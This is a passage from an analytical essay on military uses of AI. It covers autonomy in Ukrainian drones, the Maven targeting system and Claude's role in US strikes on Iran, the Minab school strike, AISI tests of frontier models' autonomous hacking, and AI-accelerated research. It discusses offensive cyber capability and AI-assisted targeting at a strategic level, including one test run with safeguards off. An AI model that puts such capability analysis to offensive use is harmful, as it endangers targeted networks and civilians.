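Ukraine's drones have been very effective, but people still steered most of them. In October 2025, Paul Scharre of CNAS told podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the tens of thousands of drones at the front were mostly under remote control. In June, Scharre (2026) wrote in Foreign Affairs that many Ukrainian drones could fly the last several hundred meters by themselves. He also wrote that some long-range drones fly up to 600 miles without GPS, navigating by matching camera images to stored satellite images. AI guidance has evidently spread, but he gives no figure for the share of drones that have it.

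Ukraine makes four million drones a year, and drones now cause most Russian casualties. Since AI guided only some of the drones, their effect probably comes mostly from cheap production and skilled pilots. Ding's view that AI in Ukraine's drones is overhyped therefore reasonably describes the war so far, even if the guidance works as well as its makers claim.

The tactical gains haven't decided the war either. In ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin*, from the same February 2025 conversation, Joshi said strike drones had greatly improved Ukraine's tactical position, but he didn't think the country was doing well overall. Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seem to make the front more static, because each side can see the other gathering troops for an attack.

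Soldiers can use this kind of guidance without changing much else. Ukraine's speed in fielding it therefore only weakly supports Anthropic's claim of "weeks, not years," at least where a headquarters would have to reorganize its work around a general model.

Newer AI could matter more if drones took on harder jobs. Scharre expects swarms of thousands that search wide areas, choose targets and coordinate attacks among themselves. Horowitz, who joined Joshi in the ChinaTalk interview, pointed out that drones communicating with one another give the enemy a signal to jam or hack. He suggested that a military might prefer to have one person oversee perhaps 50 weapons, each of which flies the last two kilometers on its own. Simple guidance could therefore remain useful even after true swarms become possible.

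### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported hitting 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by April 9, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the steps military staffs normally take before a strike. Intelligence officers build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not hit, such as schools. A specialist matches each target with a suitable weapon, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, which the operations staff use to write orders for individual units.

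Maven combines the data and tools for much of this work in one program. Its Central Command version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff had previously moved information by hand between eight or nine systems.

In Iran, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to press reports summarized in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. It also recommended weapons based on current stocks and past results against similar targets. Pentagon policy still required a person to select every target.

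CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. But the pace soon fell. In a sworn statement, Stanley put the total for the first 96 hours at 2,000 targets, so the next three days averaged about 330 each, which was also the average for the 39-day campaign. A likely reason for the busy first day is that planners had prepared many of the targets before the war. The United States also needed enough aircraft and missiles to hit them, so the tenfold increase can't be credited to AI alone.

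### Old and new AI inside Maven

Some parts of Maven are much older than others. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in drone video, and Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to the classified networks where Maven runs. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on, since the parts that merge data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and that it had no connection to weapons.

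CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed that American forces used Claude in the opening attack. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have named the version. SOFX's *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Gov’ AI Models for U.S. National Security Applications* (2025) reports that Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models for classified work in June 2025, when some agencies were already using them. If Central Command was still using one of those, the model was at least eight months old when the war began. A version from the start of the Palantir partnership would have been more than 15 months old, while a later update could have been much newer.

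The Pentagon has also credited xAI's Grok. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes Stanley's statement, which presented the 2,000 strikes as proof of the efficiency that Grok made possible but didn't explain how the military had used Grok. The government filed the statement in June to defend xAI against a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power its data centers, so it had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance. After the war had begun, CSIS named Anthropic as the only company whose language models had powered Maven up to then. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* also reports that Maven ran on Claude first. Grok may therefore have played little or no part in those four days.

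The older parts of Maven account for much of its value. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed about 20 people instead of more than 2,000 to match the performance of the best targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those exercises probably took place before Claude was part of Maven. In March 2026 the Marine Corps planned to use Maven without Claude because of the Pentagon's ban, an officer told Janes. The rest of the system is therefore evidently useful on its own.

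But language models may add a great deal too. An anonymous intelligence official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, a job that took 50 hours would take five with computer vision and one with both. The newer AI accounts for only four of the 49 hours saved, but a military with both would still work five times faster than a rival with only the older kind, which could matter against moving targets.

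The official's estimate compares having a language model with having none. It doesn't measure how much a new model improves on one from the previous year, which is the advantage a research lead of several months would provide. A test of that would compare two models of different ages, used by the same staff with the same data. No such results from the war are public.

### The strike on a school in Minab

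On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. Officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters, but the Pentagon still hadn't published its inquiry by late November.

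The school building had once belonged to a neighboring military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the U.S. military's target data remained out of date. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, adds that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

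Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir responded that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that investigators blamed old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. The exact role of AI remains unresolved.

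A more capable model might have noticed the soccer field if someone had given it the images and told it to check, but it couldn't have read the analyst's note in a system it had no access to. Connecting the databases and assigning someone to verify old entries would probably have done more to prevent the strike than a newer model. Militaries made such mistakes long before AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But AI can multiply the effects of bad data by letting staff approve far more targets in the time they once needed to check a few.

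### What the strikes achieved

By July, the head of Central Command was warning Washington that his list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted," according to an Axios report cited in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By then, faster target selection could add little. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that in early December Iran was still threatening shipping in the strait and the United States was blockading Iranian trade.

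Iran also did considerable damage with much cheaper weapons. It launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in the 39-day campaign, according to Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Iranian attacks killed seven American service members, hit several radars, and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. One was a $300 million E-3 radar plane, of which the United States has only 15 left.

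Six of the seven died on March 1, when a jet-powered Shahed drone hit an American outpost at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. American radar did not detect it, according to an Army report described in Times Republican's *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army concluded that it had done everything possible to prevent casualties. But soldiers who were there said the Pentagon had ignored warnings about the port's weak protection against drones, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026).

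Defending against such drones is expensive. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and Scharre gives estimates of $35,000 and $7,000 for a Shahed, so the interceptor costs about 114 to 571 times as much as the drone. Newer interceptors cost as little as $15,000, which would solve most of the problem if the Pentagon could buy enough of them. During the war, the United States used about half of its Patriot missiles and 50 to 80% of its THAAD interceptors, which defend against ballistic missiles.

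Iran's successful attacks suggest that AI couldn't make up for poorly protected bases and a shortage of cheap interceptors. They don't show that older AI can beat newer AI, because Iran's weapons may have contained hardly any AI. Most drones still depend on a pilot or on simple automation, such as flying to preset coordinates, and missiles destroyed the E-3.

### Has the United States lost its technological lead?

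In past decades the United States had major leads in stealth and precision weapons. Scharre argues that it has no such lead in drones or AI, the two technologies he thinks are now transforming war, and that it won't be able to gain one. Anyone can buy or build cheap drones, and the US Army is acquiring only 50,000, about one for every 80 that Ukraine makes in a year. He describes the United States and China as at "essentially technological parity" in AI because Chinese models are only a few months behind. He writes that adopting a new capability first matters more than having a technological lead.

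He supports this with Biddle's finding that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the two sides' military technology differed in age by less than three years on average. Because such small gaps were common, how armies used their weapons usually mattered more than how new the weapons were. An American AI lead of less than a year would be small by that standard. But AI has recently improved much faster than tanks or artillery did, so a one-month lead in AI may matter more than a one-month lead in those weapons.

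Scharre's claim of parity was more accurate in June than it is in December, because American companies have since extended their lead. He still sees some value in research leads. He wants tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, and argues that extending a three-month lead to 18 months would give the American military time to adopt new AI. But he thinks the lead has little military value if the Pentagon wastes that time.

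*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) similarly attributes America's problems with military AI to its institutions rather than its technology. In *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), the Foreign Affairs issue that also contains Scharre's article, the retired admiral Dennis Blair is less alarmed and calls panic about China's military edge misguided.

### What carries over to a war with China

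Neither war was between two countries with near-frontier AI. Iran had nothing comparable to America's AI industry, and American aircraft dominated its skies. In a war with the United States, China would have good planning AI of its own, and there is no direct evidence yet on whether somewhat better planning AI helps against such an opponent.

American forces would also have trouble using Maven against China as freely as they did against Iran. Maven depends on a constant flow of data from satellites, drones and other sensors, and the PLA plans to attack the connections that carry it. If it succeeded, a small model on a missile or drone could keep working while a much better one in a distant data center received no data.

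Limited munitions could make newer AI more valuable. If the United States had enough missiles for only a few weeks of fighting, as Chhabra warned, a longer list of targets would help little, and choosing the right ones would matter more. That requires judging how the enemy would respond and which losses would change its plans. A frontier model might judge this much better than one from a year earlier. The war with Iran provides no evidence that it would, since commanders seem to have used AI mainly to find and strike targets faster.

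Ukraine's experience with short-range drones is also hard to apply to a war over Taiwan. An essay in Foreign Affairs argues that these drones have been so effective partly because neither side controls the air and both rely on small infantry attacks against fixed defenses. A war over Taiwan would begin largely at sea and in the air, where most small drones lack the range to be useful. Ukraine's explosive drone boats are a closer precedent. Scharre credits these boats and antiship missiles with sinking 13 Russian ships in two years, and a $300,000 boat can disable a warship worth hundreds of millions.

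Image-based guidance would still help against jamming, and both countries can build it. China has the advantage in numbers because the Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small commercial drones, which many military drones are based on. American buyers avoid DJI for security reasons and pay far more for American-made drones, many of which still contain Chinese parts.

Newer AI may be more useful underwater. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a pilot can't steer an underwater drone most of the way and then let a simple recognition model take over at the end. The drone would have to find its way, identify ships and respond to surprises with little or no help. That is much harder than following a tank for a few hundred meters, so a more capable model could make a larger difference if it can run on the drone's own computer.

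## Cyber operations, where the newest models may count most

The case that frontier research matters more than deployment is stronger for hacking than for most other military uses of AI. A small team of specialists can start using a better hacking model soon after it exists, and can run many copies at once. A new drone, by contrast, has to be built in a factory, and a new planning system requires headquarters staff to change how they work.

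An attacker usually looks for an unrepaired flaw in the target's software. If nobody else knows about it, the flaw can stay useful for years. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 secret flaws and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. Outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of them in a year. AI that searches for flaws should shorten those lifetimes. But while only one country has such AI, that country can uncover flaws its rival has been saving and collect new ones that the rival can't find.

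### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave defenders access first, through a program called Project Glasswing. The program's partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

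Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was 16 years old, in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Both flaws were real, and the developers had already fixed them, though Anthropic chose these examples to impress.

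The web browser Firefox gives an idea of what defenders gained. According to Anthropic, its developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. The count doesn't show how many of those bugs an attacker could have used.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at the attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

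A newer version of Mythos did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed the simulation The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI explains that some people saw little difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because they were looking at tests of the earlier Mythos version. Either way, Anthropic's lead over its main American competitor was short.

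The US government wanted both to use Mythos and to keep it from others. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones, has reportedly used the model despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. The NSA can use a software flaw for spying or for defense, but rarely for both, because once it reports the flaw, the developer repairs it for everyone, including the agency's targets. In June the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

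One cybersecurity analyst in China wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun" while China was still sharpening its swords. Anthropic quotes the remark in a paper that argues for a longer American lead, so it probably chose the remark for its vividness. But China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has also expressed concern. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen didn't say that anyone had used them against China.

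American models have since gone further. For *Zero Energy*, its hardest simulation, AISI deliberately planted no way into a company network and had security specialists review the design, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, but an American intelligence agency might get a version without them.

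### How long Chinese models take to catch up

AISI compares the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, with earlier closed models that perform about equally well. Each lag in this table is the time between the two models' releases. The first three rows come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the last two from its tests in December 2026.

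| Chinese model | American model with similar results | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short exercises | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Short exercises | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | New simulated networks | 4 months |
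| None yet | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Zero Energy | Unknown |

Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months, so Chinese labs have gained some ground. AISI judges in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap has "broadly held" since July. On the smaller of the new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. The two models performed about equally, since one extra success in so few attempts doesn't put Kimi ahead.

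If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as April's Mythos Preview, a Chinese company reached Mythos Preview's level in about six months. That is much sooner than the 11 months scaling01 forecast in July, although that forecast was for general ability. It also means Kimi K3's weakness in hacking may have lasted only until the next version.

Press reports sometimes put Chinese models closer. In June, researchers said that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Mythos in some bug-finding tasks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). But finding a bug is only part of an attack. In UK AISI and CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of The Last Ones on average. In October, its successor, GLM-5.3, completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an open model, according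 to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

A lead of a few months matters more in hacking than in most fields because progress is so fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, so the difference may now be larger.

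A weaker model can partly make up for this by trying more often. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, Kimi K3 needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds six times in ten needs three. The extra 19 attempts cost only money in a simulation without defenders, but in a real military network the first few failures might alert a security team, and the attacker might never get another chance. A research lead therefore probably matters most against well-defended targets, which AISI's early simulations didn't include.

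### When both sides find more flaws

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. At first the attacker gains, because both sides find so few flaws that they seldom find the same ones, and the attacker can use most of those it discovers. Later the defender gains, because it has found and repaired most of the flaws the attacker discovers.

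A simplified version of the idea can show what a research lead adds. Suppose a country's software has *N* flaws. The attacker finds a share *a* of them, the defender independently finds a share *d*, and the defender installs repairs for a share *r* of the flaws it finds. Then:

$$\text{flaws the attacker can use} = N \times a \times (1 - r\,d)$$

The table uses assumed shares and 100 flaws.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Repairs installed | Flaws the attacker can use |
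|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | All | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | All | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | All | 9 |
| 90% | 50% | All | 45 |
| 50% | 90% | All | 5 |
| 50% | 90% | Half | 27.5 |

When both sides have equally good AI, improvements first help the attacker and then the defender, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expect. But if the United States finds 90% of flaws and China finds 50%, the Americans have 45 flaws to use against China, and China has five to use against them. A lead can therefore be valuable even when better AI for everyone would favor defense. In the last row, the Americans keep their research lead but install only half of their repairs, which leaves them slightly more exposed than if they had no lead and installed every repair.

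The example exaggerates the leader's advantage. AI models from different companies probably find many of the same flaws, and both countries run much of the same software. If an American company repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, Chinese users get the repair too, and the NSA loses a flaw it could have used. Project Glasswing therefore used much of Anthropic's head start to protect everyone who installs updates, including people in China.

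In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict*, CSET analyst Lohn (2025) looked beyond the number of software flaws. He collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and asked how AI would affect each. He concluded that AI strengthens some of the arguments, weakens others and leaves some unchanged.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks attackers have the advantage for now, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He argues that an AI agent can tell whether an attack worked much more easily than whether a network has become safer. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a failed repair can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. Defenders therefore want a person to approve each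 change, which slows them down.

### Repairs on paper and in the field

Software companies have responded quickly. By November, large ones were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

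But a patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. In March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a flaw that the NSA had secretly been exploiting. Two months later, after the NSA's tools had leaked, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to hit hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. The NSA had found the flaw first, but its discovery ended up helping an attacker because so many computers still lacked the patch.

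Security flaws are harder to fix in weapons than in office computers, since engineers may have to test each change for safety and wait until a ship or aircraft is available. GAO's 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* described one program that had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test. If that is at all typical, most of the additional flaws that a frontier model finds in the Pentagon's weapons will go uncorrected.

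Attackers don't necessarily need the newest models either. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses exploited were new, and many of the attackers used cheap open models. The victims' main problem was neglected basic security, which the NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes to years of "tech on the cheap." These attackers seem to have been mostly ordinary criminals, but military hackers could exploit the same unrepaired servers.

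After AISI's Zero Energy tests, the NCSC told organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. If it works, better models would speed up patching as well as the search for flaws. But Chismon says such agents can't be relied on yet.

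### Getting in before the war

AISI's early simulations started with the attacker already inside the network. In a war, entry may be the hardest part, particularly if the defender has separated important systems from the internet.

Keeping a system off the internet doesn't fully protect it. The control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant weren't connected to the internet, but an operation widely attributed to the United States and Israel still got the Stuxnet malware into them. The malware destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, though Iran went on enriching uranium. The operation took years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. An advanced AI model could have shortened the programming, but it couldn't have supplied secret details of the plant that nobody had collected.

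China has also gained access to American networks in advance. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis. The group got in long before any model could hack by itself, so a country that is behind in AI can still hold dangerous access. The newest American models would help find such intruders if the owners of power grids and ports allowed their use.

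Past cyber campaigns have often disappointed the people who ordered them. Ash Carter, who as defense secretary sent US Cyber Command against the Islamic State, wrote in *A Lasting Defeat* (2017) that he was "largely disappointed" with the results. Just before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, Carnegie Endowment, 2022) concludes that such attacks may have modestly helped the initial invasion but did negligible damage afterward.

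The next campaign could be more effective, because AI agents can do work for which Russia and the United States had too few skilled hackers. But a hacked system often comes back within days, while a bombed bridge may take months to rebuild. Even with a very good hacking model, a military would therefore need ships, aircraft and troops ready to exploit the interruption and turn it into a lasting gain.

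### What a lead of several months can buy

On AISI's tests, the American lead in hacking is four to seven months, measured between release dates. The US government's lead could be somewhat longer if it gets models before the public does. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, and the same early access for the government would extend its lead to between five and a half and eight and a half months. Chinese agencies might also get early access to Chinese models, which would shorten the lead again. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a month before it published the weights, and the company may have had the finished model for some time before the release.

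A window of this length is enough to find and repair many flaws in browsers, phones and cloud services, which update quickly. It is also enough to steal a lot of information or enter networks that weaker models can't break into. Some of that access could last longer, as Volt Typhoon's did, though the target might find the intruders once it has an equally good model. The window is too short to replace the software in most ships, aircraft and power stations. It would directly affect the outcome of a war only if the fighting started within those months, either by chance or because the leading country chose to start it then.

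Encryption may be an exception, because replacing a broken method across a government can take years. American agencies have warned that AI companies found weaknesses in some encryption systems now in use. The NSA reportedly pressed the companies to limit such research, and Anthropic said on December 8 that it would bar all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, according to Martin. A country that secretly broke a widely used method could read its rival's messages, including old ones it had recorded, and might keep that advantage long after the rival's models caught up.

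The deadline for fixing flaws in ordinary software is closer. The NCSC expects that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models at hacking during 2027. At the pace AISI has measured, an open-weight model would match the November version of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. American agencies therefore have until roughly the spring to repair their networks first, but many organizations have taken almost two months to install even half of their most urgent updates.

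## Whether a research lead could yield decisive new weapons

AI might help invent a weapon or sensor so good that the first country to have it wins before others can respond. That country could be slow at everything else and still come out ahead, which is the strongest reason to put research before deployment. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND called this the "wonder weapon" problem in February 2025. Mitre's March 2025 Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gives the example of an AI that finds so many holes in an enemy's cyber defenses that a single attack leaves the enemy unable to strike back online.

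Mitre also describes a more gradual "systemic shift" in the balance of power as militaries adopt advanced AI at scale. He writes that, judging by history, being able to adopt a technology matters more than being first to a breakthrough. A wonder weapon would be an exception. In the video of his testimony, he says the government should look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and plan for the possibility that China finds one first.

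A new missile or sensor takes much longer to put to use than a hacking tool, because engineers have to test it, factories have to build it and troops have to learn to use it. A research lead of a few months could decide a war only if it lasted through all these steps.

### A century of progress in ten years

The first section described an example from Pruet and colleagues, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. Measured by the old pace of progress, the sensors of a later year would be as good as those of:

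$$\text{equivalent year} = 2030 + 10 \times (\text{actual year} - 2030)$$

A tenfold speed-up in sensor development from 2030 would bring sensors by 2040 to the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last Columbia-class submarine should serve until about 2080, so before its first patrol it would already face sensors 50 years ahead of any its designers expected it to meet. A fivefold speed-up would bring the sensors of 2080 by 2040, and a twofold speed-up only those of 2050.

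Other AI companies also talk about a tenfold speedup. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into five to ten, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), and Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit 250 years of chemistry into 25. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell AI, and none of these figures is a measurement. MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing, calls itself "cautiously ambivalent." Pruet and colleagues also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who worry that AI could even slow science down, because researchers may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI can get good predictions out of it.

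The undersea example has some basis in current research. A submarine's metal hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors detect such distortions extremely well, but they need intense cooling. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to deploy across an ocean. AI has shown promise in the search for one, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in February 2026.

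Even much better magnetic sensors might not make submarines easy to find. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive detects it from only 2.2 times as far away. Detecting it from ten times as far away requires a sensor a thousand times as sensitive, and natural magnetic noise limits detection long before that point.

Pruet and colleagues list other candidates, including radar-absorbing coatings, new ways to break encryption, and denser batteries for drones. They add that quantum code-breaking and gene editing came as surprises, so the most important weapon may be one that nobody has anticipated.

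### Discovery

AI can now make discoveries that people had failed to make for decades, at least in mathematics. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The same month, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many proofs that certain computing problems are hard. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

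Some of these results concern tools that militaries use, such as the Fourier transform. Sonar computers use it to separate a sound into its frequencies so that the hum of a submarine's machinery stands out. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* samples. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) describes an AI proof that about *n*√(log *n*) steps are enough. For a million samples, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method might need about 4.5 times fewer steps. It could also save nothing, because these formulas leave out constant factors that can be very large. Even a faster method wouldn't make a faint sound louder, so the proof could be worth very little to a navy.

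AI is also doing more of the research on AI itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of this work Claude does, and the company estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any category. Ratings by a company's own model are weak evidence for the exact percentage, but an error in the method is unlikely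 to explain such a large rise.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate of how much faster the research is going. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the uncertainties. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic removed from the public version of the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

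If American labs kept moving at twice their old pace and Chinese labs stayed at the old one, China's lag would grow by six months a year, according to the earlier formula for a growing lead. With the lower speedup estimate of 1.4, it would grow by about three and a half months a year. The real effect should be smaller, because Chinese researchers also use AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A lead of six to nine months could then be most of the distance between today's models and superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But weapons research often requires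 physical work, while AI research happens almost entirely on computers.

### Experiments

A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist who predicts what a protein does has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Hall uses this contrast in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* to explain why AI has transformed mathematics faster than drug discovery.

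*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI, shows that the contrast affects ordinary research. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Most of the survey team work for Google or its AI lab, so they had little reason to exaggerate the limits of AI. The sample came from online panels and may include too many frequent AI users.

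Faster thinking helps only with the part of research that consists of thinking. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, *s* the factor by which AI speeds up the thinking, and *k* the factor by which it shortens the experiments. Then:

$$\text{speed-up of the whole project} = \frac{1}{\frac{w}{s} + \frac{1-w}{k}}$$

The table assumes that AI makes thinking a hundred times faster.

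| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if experiments take as long as before | Speed-up if AI shortens experiments fivefold |
|---|---|---|
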